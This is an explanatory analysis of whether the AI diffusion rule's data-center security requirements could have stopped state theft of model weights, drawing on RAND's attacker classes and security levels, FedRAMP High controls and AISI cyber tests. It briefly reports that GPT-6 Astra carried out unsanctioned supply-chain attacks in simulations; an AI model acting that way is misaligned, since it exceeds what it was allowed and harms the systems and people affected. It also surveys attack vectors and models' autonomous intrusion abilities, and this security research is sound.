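# Could the AI Diffusion Rule's Data-Center Security Requirements Have Stopped State Attackers?

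## What did the rule require, of which facilities, and did it ever apply?

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule, was a United States export regulation on advanced computer chips and the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published it on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the text concerned chips. A shorter part put the weights of AI models, their trained contents, under export control for the first time and set security conditions for the foreign data centers that would store them. In May 2025, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out whether a data center that met the conditions could have kept out the hackers and spies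 of a state such as China. But the conditions are specific enough to judge on paper.

### Weights, and what an export control can do about them

An AI model of this kind is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on whatever a user enters. Engineers design the operations and write them as code, but the output is meaningless until the model is trained. During training, the program processes huge quantities of data while an optimization algorithm adjusts the numbers that determine how much each operation counts. Those numbers are the model weights. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialized chips and several months or more, and it produces a set of files that ordinary computer equipment can store and copy. Anyone who copies the files can run the model if they have suitable chips. The designs and supporting code are easier to obtain than the weights,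 because developers often publish their designs and a competent rival can reverse engineer much of the code.

The theft of model weights can be harder to notice than the theft of chips, because the thief copies a file and leaves the original in place. The thief can then make more copies at almost no cost. BIS worried about diversion, which is the movement of exported goods or data to a forbidden user or country by resale, transfer or theft. It argued that after a single diversion of weights, it would be difficult to prevent them from spreading across the world. A developer can close the account of a customer who misuses a model over the internet, but cannot cut off someone who has the weights. That person can also more easily remove the safeguards that developers add to block help with, for example, biological weapons.

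BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which gives every controlled item a classification number. That number, the destination and the recipient determine whether the sender needs a license to export the item. A license exception lets the sender export without applying for a license if certain conditions hold. When a sender does apply, the regulations set a starting presumption of approval or denial. The system also covers items that have already left the United States, both when they are sent from one foreign country to another ("reexport") and when they pass to a new user within the same country ("transfer").

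According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, BIS has long treated sending software code abroad, or offering it for download there, as an export. It has not treated remote use of a program on an American server as an export, so long as the foreign user receives no code. The diffusion rule kept this distinction by limiting only where a model's files could be located. Customers abroad could go on using the most advanced models through programming interfaces with no new restriction.

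Thieves don't apply for export licenses, so an export control can affect theft only through the lawful exporter. The government can forbid the exporter to keep model weights in a given place, or allow it on the condition that the building, network and staff there meet a standard. The diffusion rule used both approaches.

### Which weights the rule controlled

The rule created a classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. A closed model is one whose developer has not published the weights. The total included later training, such as fine-tuning for a particular task, but not data collection and preparation.

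BIS used the amount of computation as a proxy for what a model can do, and conceded that better measures might emerge. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because weights below that level were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered comparable models, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts expected the generation of models above the threshold to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

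The control also covered foreign models. BIS held that nobody could do that much training without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. It therefore claimed jurisdiction over qualifying weights produced on such chips anywhere in the world. A French company that trained a large closed model in France on those chips would have had to follow the rule.

Two exemptions tied the control to the progress of open models. Published weights were exempt at any size, and closed models were exempt if they were weaker than the best open one. Let N be the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published model, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. A closed model was controlled only if its training took at least 10^26 operations or N, whichever was larger. For example, if N were 3 × 10^26, a closed model trained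 with 2 × 10^26 operations would be exempt even though it exceeded the basic threshold of 10^26. Companies that further trained a published model also had an allowance of 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of N, whichever was larger. In the same example, the allowance would be 7.5 × 10^25 operations.

An exporter could classify its own model, with help from BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS to decide. The exemption was based on the reasoning that nobody has a motive to steal weights weaker than those anyone can download, which is mostly right. But a benchmark average can hide a specialty, so a closed model with middling overall scores could have escaped control despite being unusually strong at, for instance, finding software flaws. The threshold would also have moved, because each stronger open release would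 have raised N and could have freed some closed models from the control and its security conditions.

### Where controlled weights could go

The rule divided the world into three groups. It treated the United States and 18 other countries and territories, the listed allies, as low risk. The listed allies were the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The countries of concern were Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in the regulations' Country Group D:5, including China and Russia. Everywhere else, including the United Arab Emirates, fell in between.

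A license was the general route to holding controlled weights abroad, and for most recipients it was close to a dead end. Section 742.6(b)(14) set a presumption of denial for any end user with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, outside the United States and the listed allies. (In the preamble BIS described the presumption differently, in one place as covering every application for weights and in another as depending on the destination. The regulation itself goes by headquarters.)

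The practical route was License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization, or AIA, the only license exception open to controlled weights. It had three conditions:

- The recipient had its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in the United States or a listed ally.
- The recipient was located outside the countries of concern.
- The weights would sit in a facility that complied with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10 to part 748 of the export regulations.

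Supplement 10 is a numbered list of 19 paragraphs. Paragraph 14 sets a cloud-security baseline and some building requirements, paragraph 15 covers networks and access to the weights, and paragraph 18 covers staff. BIS wrote the list for validated end users, which are data-center companies it approves in advance to receive controlled chips if they meet the list's terms. The diffusion rule split these users into two kinds. A "universal" validated end user had to come from the United States or a listed ally, and could build data centers anywhere outside the countries of concern. A "national" one could come from any country except those of concern, but needed a separate approval for each country in which it operated. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, the owner of the chips had to apply. Under the rule, a separate operator needed its own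 validated status.

Paragraph 8 limited where these companies could store controlled weights. They could store them in the United States or a listed ally, or elsewhere outside the countries of concern. In the latter case, a company from the United States or a listed ally had to own or operate the facility, and the facility had to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. The paragraph mainly restricted validated end users rather than granting a separate permission, and it closely resembled the license exception.

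So three of the nineteen paragraphs set the conditions for weights. The others bound validated end users, with rules on ties to foreign militaries, Chinese-made equipment, chip inventories, shipping, disposal and much else. Section 740.27, which created the exception, expressly allowed a facility to hold weights under it without belonging to a validated end user. Such a facility had to meet the three paragraphs but not most of the list, including paragraph 13, the review of foreign ownership and influence.

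The table shows who could have held controlled weights in a data center in each of three countries.

| Data center in | Company from the US or a listed ally | Emirati company | Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, under the exception, if the facility met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 | Only with a license, presumption of denial | Only with a license, presumption of denial |
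| Germany | Yes, on the same terms | Only with a license, presumption of denial | Only with a license, presumption of denial |
| China | Only with a license | Only with a license, presumption of denial | Only with a license, presumption of denial |

An American cloud company could have kept controlled weights in Abu Dhabi, even in a building owned by an Emirati landlord. The exception depended on which company obtained the weights, and paragraph 8 accepted a qualifying company as either owner or operator. A facility with an American owner and an Emirati operator also met the wording of paragraph 8, but it would have had difficulty qualifying for the exception once the operator itself obtained the weights. An Emirati company could have sought approval as a national validated end user and received large numbers of chips for Abu Dhabi, but that approval would not have let it hold controlled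 weights in a facility it both owned and ran. No validated end user could have trained a controlled model there without BIS's permission, although it could have fine-tuned one within limits and served it to customers.

In Germany, a German or American company qualified for the exception. It is less clear whether a German subsidiary of an Emirati group did. BIS's preamble excluded any company whose ultimate parent was headquartered outside the listed allies, but under section 740.27 either the company's own headquarters or its parent's could meet the location condition. An exporter would have been rash to rely on the section's looser wording.

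The exception did not cover data centers in China, whoever owned them. An American company with its own site in Shanghai would have needed a license. Oddly, because section 742.6(b)(14) refers to headquarters, its presumption of denial does not cover an American end user. It is still hard to imagine BIS granting the license.

### Did the security conditions bind facilities in allied countries?

The table's entry for Germany depends on a reading of the rule that not everyone would share. Paragraph 8, read most naturally, applies the three security paragraphs only to facilities outside the listed allies. In one part of the preamble, BIS described the exception as open to entities located in the listed allies, without mentioning the facility. In another, it presented the security conditions as protection for models stored in "destinations that pose heightened risks of diversion". Based on those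 passages alone, a data center in Frankfurt was exempt.

Section 740.27, the operative text, indicates the opposite. Its opening sentence allows exports to entities in the listed allies, but only of advanced chips and the software and technology that go with them. Weights appear separately in paragraph (a)(2)(ii), "subject to the additional requirements in paragraph (a)(3)". Paragraph (a)(3) authorizes the export of weights and requires that they be stored in a facility that complies with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, with no exemption for allies. Elsewhere in the preamble, BIS said outright that exporters could not use the exception unless the end user had put those measures in place.

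The word "also" in (a)(3) fits this reading badly. It implies that an earlier sentence had already authorized some exports of weights, but none does. The word may be left over from an earlier draft. Without an earlier authorization, though, an exempt facility in Frankfurt would have nothing to rely on, so the better conclusion is that the three paragraphs bound facilities in Germany as well as in the Emirates. A company that could not meet their requirements in Germany could still apply for a license, and BIS promised a presumption of approval for exports to the listed allies.

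A developer that kept its weights in a data center inside the United States exported nothing, so it needed no exception and faced none of the exception's conditions. US export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, but the rule waived this for permanent regular employees of companies from the United States and the listed allies.

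### From publication to repeal

BIS had opened its validated end user program to data centers on October 2, 2024, three months before the diffusion rule overhauled it. The rule took legal effect on January 13, 2025, two days before publication. Most of its duties were to begin on May 15, 2025, but exporters and data centers had until January 15, 2026 to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18. BIS thus planned to control model weights for eight months before requiring the security measures.

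In May 2025, two days before the first deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. The head of BIS, Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler, told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. In a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and likely to hold back American innovation. BIS also promised a simpler replacement.

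A year after the press release, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect. Commerce had told GAO that it had only begun the rescission and that the framework would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until a new rulemaking was complete. GAO also found that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies to consider their legal risk, because the limitation period for export violations is five years and a later government might treat shipments made in the meantime as violations.

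The security paragraphs were therefore still law when the January 15, 2026 deadline arrived. Six weeks later, BIS sent the White House a final rule for review, a step toward rescinding parts of the framework, but withdrew it on March 13, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Miller & Chevalier's summary of BIS's regulatory plan put the formal rescission no later than September 30, the end of the 2026 fiscal year, a date that has also passed.

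The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about Chinese companies that rent computing power in foreign data centers. BIS stated there that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists two parts that survived the repeal, a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of US jurisdiction over foreign-made advanced chips. Classification 4E091 did not survive, so paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 no longer have any controlled weights to protect. Those paragraphs were binding law for the ten months between their compliance date and the repeal, but the officials in charge of them had orders not to enforce them.

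## What can the strongest state attackers do, and what are the graded security levels?

"State attacker" is too broad a term for judging a security rule. An intelligence service can spend a few weeks on one company and several years on another, and a defense that stops the first operation may do nothing against the second. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a May 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors, sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defenses into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level should probably stop attackers in the class with the same number. The scale covers only the theft of weights, not sabotage or the misuse of a model through its normal interface.

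### The five attacker classes

RAND defined each class by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and by what the attackers have before they begin.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
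| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for the insider, access to the organization |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the resources of a state |
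| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

The figures are rough ceilings on a continuum, and each class has all the capacities of the classes below it.

From OC3 to OC4, the budget grows tenfold and the labor twentyfold, from five person-years (ten people for six months) to 100 (100 people for a year). But the larger change is in what the attackers can do. A criminal gang is mostly a team of hackers, while an OC4 operation also has people who recruit human sources and people who get into buildings. The government behind it can give its staff legal cover and intercept communications for them. OC5 has ten times as many people as OC4 and a hundred times as much money, and its staff may use techniques that outside experts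 won't discover for years.

The budgets understate what a state can bring to an operation, because they exclude past spending. RAND's example is a flaw in the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to find or buy. A gang has to raise that sum, while a state that found the flaw for an earlier operation can reuse it at little extra cost.

The classes describe operations, so one country, such as China, could mount an OC4 operation against one data center and an OC5 operation against another. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but reserved OC5 for the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritize most. The weights of the best American model would be an obvious target for an OC5 operation, so a company that stores them abroad would be unwise to plan only for routine espionage.

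### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

To find out what each class could do, the RAND team interviewed 32 experts, including six government specialists in national security and eight senior security staff from leading AI companies. The team used these interviews and published sources to compile 38 "attack vectors", or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. It included a vector if it found a real case, if most experts who commented thought the vector was new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that remain secret.

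Fifteen of the vectors are ordinary hacking. Each involves running unauthorized code, stealing or guessing credentials, undermining the access control system, or getting around the main defenses, for example by finding a less protected copy of the weights. Five are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. Three involve hard-to-reach data or networks, seven involve physical access, three go through suppliers, and five rely on human intelligence, such as bribery or extortion.

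The experts then estimated each class's chance of success with each vector. A score of 1 stands for a chance of up to 20 percent, 2 for 20 to 40 percent, 3 for 40 to 60, 4 for 60 to 80, and 5 for more than 80 percent. These rows show where criminals and states differ, and where they don't:

| Attack vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
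| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to air-gapped networks | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Evasion of physical access control systems | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the vendor and the wider security community, so the victim has no patch to install. A good criminal group can probably find and use one. The strongest state attackers hold many at once, which matters most when a target has several layers of defense and the attacker needs a separate flaw to breach each one. An air-gapped network has no connection to the outside world. A side-channel attack reads secrets from what equipment gives off, such as electromagnetic radiation.

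Nine attack vectors score 1 for OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, though the count is eight in RAND's text and about a dozen in its summary. Six of the nine require physical action or influence over people: evading entry controls, breaking into protected hardware, armed break-in, military takeover, getting an agent hired, and using leverage over the organization. A data center that hardened only its networks would have no defense against these six.

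The scores are for a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 security, plus whatever specific defense the vector is meant to overcome, so they are not the odds of stealing weights from a well-defended facility. Success means the attackers get usefully closer to the weights. The scores also account for the attackers' willingness, so a low number can mean a state could carry out an attack but would not risk it.

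RAND called its estimates a rough average of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts broadly agreed about ordinary hacking and the three weaker attacker classes. They agreed much less about OC4 and OC5, and about physical, human and supply-chain attacks, and were especially divided over zero-days at scale and side channels. The estimates are therefore least reliable where they matter most to the question of state theft. RAND also gave reasons to think they are too low. Government experts told the team that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, and states may have methods that nobody outside has thought of.

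### What the security levels promise

RAND used the scores to build the levels. It assigned each measure against a given vector to the lowest level whose matching attacker class scored above 1 on that vector, then adjusted the lists with the experts. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What a system at this level should do | Independent layers of security | Government baseline added at this level |
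|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwart amateur attempts | None specified | None |
| SL2 | Likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts | None specified | Federal guidelines for secure software development |
| SL3 | Likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Two | NIST SP 800-171, for sensitive but unclassified information held by contractors |
| SL4 | Likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Four | FedRAMP High |
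| SL5 | Plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | Eight | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret compartmented information |

In this scheme, thwarting an operation means keeping the attackers from getting the weights, even if they break into an office network or steal something else. RAND expected an SL4 system to stop most OC4 operations, but said only that someone could plausibly claim the same for an SL5 system against OC5 operations. The definitions don't give percentages for "likely" or "most". Even a high percentage may not be enough for weights, because a single theft is permanent. Suppose an SL4 facility stops 90 percent of OC4 operations, and ten separate operations target it while the model is still valuable. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

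SL4 includes FedRAMP High, which was also the cloud-security baseline in paragraph 14 of the diffusion rule. FedRAMP High is the strictest of the baselines that cloud services must meet to hold unclassified US government data. In RAND (2024), however, it is only one of about forty measures that SL4 adds to everything in SL1 through SL3. It appears under risk and security assessments, next to exercises in which the defenders try to extract their own weights. The other additions include much stricter rules for networks, buildings and staff. A cloud service certified at FedRAMP High could therefore lack most of SL4, and could even fall short of SL3, which has its own requirements for who and what may access the weights.

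### How far to trust the scale

The whole scheme rests on judgment. Nobody has built an SL4 data center and measured how often 100 professionals could breach it in a year. RAND's experts agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but disagreed about the details of SL3 and the fundamentals of the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

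The RAND team replied that the levels were a starting point for security teams and explicitly not a standard, and warned that a fixed list can draw attention away from an organization's own weaknesses. That answers the objection for an engineer who wants a plan, but is less reassuring for a government that wants assurance. The levels are safer to use for identifying weak security than for proving strong security, because a facility that lacks most of the SL4 measures probably can't stop an OC4 operation, but one that has them all might still fail.

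A defender must also close every path to the weights, because a state needs only one. RAND agreed, and stressed that spending more on defenses against malicious code does not make up for weak physical security or a bribable employee. Layers help because most paths take several steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a theft requires three steps and the attackers have a 70 percent chance at each. They then complete the whole path about 34 percent of the time. But if they have four such independent paths, they succeed on at least one about 81 percent of the time. Adding layers to the best-defended path does little once the others are easier.

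RAND's security levels are probably too optimistic for some data centers abroad. RAND mostly assumed that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. It noted that organizations have a significantly harder time protecting themselves where the local intelligence services use state power for cyber or physical operations on their own soil. The diffusion rule would have allowed weights in many countries outside the listed allies, and in some of them the host state could have been such an attacker.

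Some experts doubt that anyone can reach the top of the scale. In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that nobody could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard practice. But it had left out measures that need novel research, and expected that companies could reach SL5 with more development work and help from the national security community. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-led a task force on SL5, estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. Thiergart thought SL5 was still worth attempting, but only if industry and government built it together. An SL5 Standard followed in 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale from weights to research know-how and similarly concluded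 that some measures at the top levels might need government support and years of preparation.

On this evidence, a regulation that gave data centers one year to comply could not realistically have required SL5, and SL4 would have been a very ambitious target.

### Cheap intrusion by AI

The RAND scores reflect what attackers could do in 2024, and the team warned that some scores could change substantially. Those for ordinary hacking probably have changed a great deal. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests whether AI models can break into simulated company networks without human help. In April 2026, a model became the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder simulations in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

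AI models solved the hardest test so far, called Zero Energy, in its first round of testing. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, gives the results for three OpenAI models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Unlike earlier tests, Zero Energy had no planted route for the model to find, and its designers had worked through the likely threats and put the network through a security design review, according to the accompanying paper, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, once in about five hours, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Its median cost was $168.

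On RAND's scale, an OC1 attacker is an amateur with several days and up to $1,000. RAND used people, time and money to measure what an operation can achieve, but they stop being a good measure when a model can do skilled work for $168.

However, the test conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse such work, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. No defenders were watching the network or responding, whereas a staffed security team might have noticed the models and cut them off. Tests on real products gave less dramatic results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from Irregular, the security firm run by RAND co-author Dan Lahav, covers challenges that include finding zero-days in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither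 model solved any in the top "elite" category.

Attacks outside the laboratory fit this more limited picture. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, which the agency attributed largely to attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Attackers now work faster, at lower cost and more persistently, but they exploit old weaknesses. Criminals can't download the Astra models and remove the safeguards, so they have to find a way around the safeguards or wait for open models to catch up. AISI found that open models' lag in hacking ability had shrunk below the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025, but cautioned that they might take longer to match the latest jumps.

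RAND's table helps show which abilities could spread to weaker attackers. A group that once needed years of training to find flaws, gain wider access inside a network and move toward valuable data can now hand much of that work to a model, so the low scores for OC1 and OC2 in ordinary hacking are probably already out of date. If models can also find zero-days cheaply in hardened products, OC3 groups will have a stock of them closer to what RAND credited to states.

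An AI model could write a gang's application for a job at a data center, but the gang would still need a trained person to pass the interviews under a false identity and carry a device past the guards. It would also need a government to supply a convincing false background and protect that person afterwards. RAND's experts already rated criminals as fairly good at bribery, so the gap between criminals and states here is mainly in long-term agents. Software also doesn't give anyone a state's power to tap communication lines or the access that an intelligence service has built up over decades.

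A model can attack a supplier's code remotely, but it can't intercept a shipment of servers or compel a manufacturer to cooperate. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Defenders have the same AI tools. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), NCSC head Richard Horne pointed out that AI helps vendors find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month. Over time, this could eliminate some of the zero-days that states have saved. For now, though, a data center that is slow to install patches is at greater risk, because attackers exploit the flaws they fix sooner. Even if a criminal group reaches OC4 standards in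 hacking, an OC4 state service can use the same models to run more operations at once, and can send people to the targets where hacking alone fails.

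## What does FedRAMP High certify, and who would have checked the foreign facilities?

Paragraph 14 of Supplement 10 required data centers to comply with NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls, in line with FedRAMP High, and it listed nine extra controls by number. It did not refer to RAND's levels. Every year an accredited assessor had to attest that the data center complied. How much protection these requirements would have provided depends on what the FedRAMP High baseline contains and how closely anyone would have checked the data centers.

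### How the government builds a baseline

A baseline starts with a judgment about harm. Under FIPS 199, a federal standard, an agency rates the harm that would result from its information leaking (a loss of confidentiality), being altered (integrity) or becoming unavailable (availability). Each rating is low, moderate or high, and high means severe or catastrophic.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which like BIS is part of the Commerce Department, publishes a set of controls for each level. The highest of the three ratings determines the level because, according to NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a failure in one respect usually leads to failures in the others. For the same reason, NIST does not sort controls by the kind of harm they prevent.

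The diffusion rule settled the rating in advance. Data centers had to treat advanced model weights as high on all three counts. Theft is a loss of confidentiality, and a high rating for that alone would have led to the same baseline, but the company had to carry out all of it. Some of the controls have little to do with thieves, such as those on fire, water damage and emergency lighting. Others can even create new targets. The baseline requires backups at a second site, which gives a thief another copy to go after. (FedRAMP High does require encryption for backups.)

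FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, adapts NIST's baselines for the cloud services that federal agencies use. FedRAMP High adds controls to NIST's high baseline. It had 410 controls when BIS published the diffusion rule, according to FedRAMP's *Rev 5 Transition Overview Presentation*. The current list, in FedRAMP (2026), has 409 because the program dropped the control on plans for fixing known weaknesses. These totals include "enhancements", which extend a control and carry a number in brackets. FedRAMP High includes only some of the controls in the catalog. For access control, it includes 50 of the catalog's 131 controls and enhancements, as FedRAMP's *Access Control (AC)* shows.

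### What a control looks like

Many controls contain blanks. AC-10, for example, requires an organization to limit how many sessions a user can have open at once, but lets it choose the limit for each type of account. FedRAMP used to fill in most of the blanks itself. For AC-10, it allowed three sessions for accounts with special privileges and two for ordinary accounts, though it proposed to adjust these values in 2026.

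To assess AC-10, an assessor would read the session limit in the provider's documents, inspect the system's settings, talk to the administrators and perhaps try to open more sessions than the limit allows. The provider passes if the extra login fails. Under FedRAMP's guidance, assessors should use configuration data and test results where these answer the question, and may check a sample where a full review would add little. They should also interview the provider's engineers and then test their explanations. The aim, according to FedRAMP (2026), is to determine whether the provider has accurately documented its processes and security goals.

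A pass on AC-10 therefore shows that the session limit works, but not that the person behind each session is an employee. A spy with a stolen administrator password could open a second session while the administrator works in the first. Other controls in the baseline might catch the spy, including multi-factor authentication and monitoring for unusual account use. Several hundred controls of this kind make a system considerably harder to attack than an average company's, but the assessor tests them one by one, which doesn't show whether an intelligence service could find a path through all of them.

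### The nine added controls

FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* reproduces the wording of the NIST controls. The table lists the nine controls that BIS added, in plain language, with the attackers each would hinder most.

| Control | What it demands | Attackers it would hinder |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(7), role-based access | Grant access according to defined job roles | Insiders and credential thieves whose role does not include the weights |
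| AT-2(1), practical exercises | Train staff with simulated incidents, such as fake phishing emails | Criminals and opportunists who deceive staff |
| CA-8(3), facility penetration testing | Have testers try to get past the building's entry controls | Intruders no more skilled than the testers |
| CM-7(4), software blocklist | Stop programs on a list of forbidden software from running | Amateurs with well-known tools |
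| CM-11(2), software installation | Let only users with privileged status install software | Hackers who control an ordinary employee's account |
| IR-4(14), security operations center | Maintain a team that watches for attacks and responds to them | Hackers of any class who leave traces the team can recognize |
| PE-3(3), continuous guards | Post guards at chosen entrances day and night | Burglars and other lone intruders |
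| PM-3, security resources | Plan and provide a budget for the security program | Nobody directly |
| PS-7, external personnel | Hold contractors' staff to security rules and require notice when they leave | Former contractors and anyone using their accounts |

Some controls on the list add little or nothing to FedRAMP High. The baseline already includes PS-7, and it also includes CM-7(5), which is stricter than the listed CM-7(4). CM-7(4) blocks only programs on a list of forbidden software, whereas CM-7(5) blocks every program that is not on a list of approved software. Custom malware from a state laboratory would be on neither list, so CM-7(4) would let it run, while CM-7(5) would block it unless the attackers found a way to run it inside an approved program.

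The additions useful against an OC4 operation are the security operations center, the guards and the tests of the building, but the catalog largely lets the company decide how strong all three are. The company chooses how often testers try to enter and which entrances the guards control. IR-4(14) requires the company only to establish and maintain a security operations center, so two people on a night shift could meet the wording, as could a large team of experts.

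### What NIST assumed about spies and insiders

NIST published the assumptions behind the baselines in Section 2.3 of the October 2020 edition, with updates to December 10, 2020. The baselines assume, for instance, that several people use each system and that it is connected to a network. The section also lists assumptions that are "not addressed in the baselines", including that insider threats and advanced persistent threats exist within organizations. Where these apply, NIST wrote, an organization will probably need additional controls from the catalog.

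"Advanced persistent threat" is the government's term for an attacker with great skill and resources who pursues a target over a long period and adapts to its defenses. The term describes RAND's OC4 and OC5 well. When NIST chose the high baseline, it did not assume that a foreign intelligence service was inside the network or that an employee was working for one. The operator of a data center full of controlled weights would have been wise to assume both.

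The baseline is still of some use against spies. NIST wrote that it considered threats as far as it could, and patches and a second login factor hinder state hackers too. FedRAMP also added to NIST's selection, including red-team exercises, in which testers imitate a real attacker, and controls to prevent exfiltration, analyze traffic for covert exfiltration, and handle incidents involving insiders.

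According to the assessment firm Schellman, FedRAMP chose its controls by scoring how well each one prevents, detects or responds to the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of methods seen in real attacks. This is the best argument that FedRAMP High takes serious attackers into account. However, Schellman says the scoring also helped FedRAMP keep added controls to a minimum. The catalog also can't cover state attacks that remain secret.

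BIS could reply that it had followed NIST's advice by adding the nine controls in paragraph 14 and the network and staff measures in paragraphs 15 and 18. Paragraph 14 also required a security plan that reviewed an adversary's capabilities, intentions and opportunities. A company that did this review honestly would have concluded that foreign states wanted the weights, and could have strengthened its defenses. But the paragraph did not specify what companies had to do in response to the review, so a company could describe the danger accurately and still do little about it.

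The government has a separate instruction for its national security systems, CNSS (2022), but BIS chose the civilian baseline, FedRAMP High. That was practical for commercial data centers because large cloud companies already knew FedRAMP High and a market of assessors existed. The later SL5 Standard draws on the same control catalog, so the catalog was not the limitation, and BIS could have selected many more than nine controls from it.

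### Who would have done the checking

In the traditional FedRAMP process, an independent assessor tests a cloud service. A federal agency that wants to use the service, called the sponsor, reviews the risk and signs an authorization to operate. The FedRAMP office then reviews the application. The sponsor has a reason to be careful, because its own data will be on the service.

The diffusion rule kept only the assessor from the FedRAMP process. Paragraph 14 required a data center to be consistent with FedRAMP High, but not to hold a FedRAMP authorization. A commercial data center in Abu Dhabi might have no US agency as a customer, and so no sponsor. Its assessor would have attested compliance each year, and the company would have made the attestation available to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Paragraph 14 did not require the FedRAMP office to look at the attestation, or BIS to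 approve the assessor's findings before the model weights arrived.

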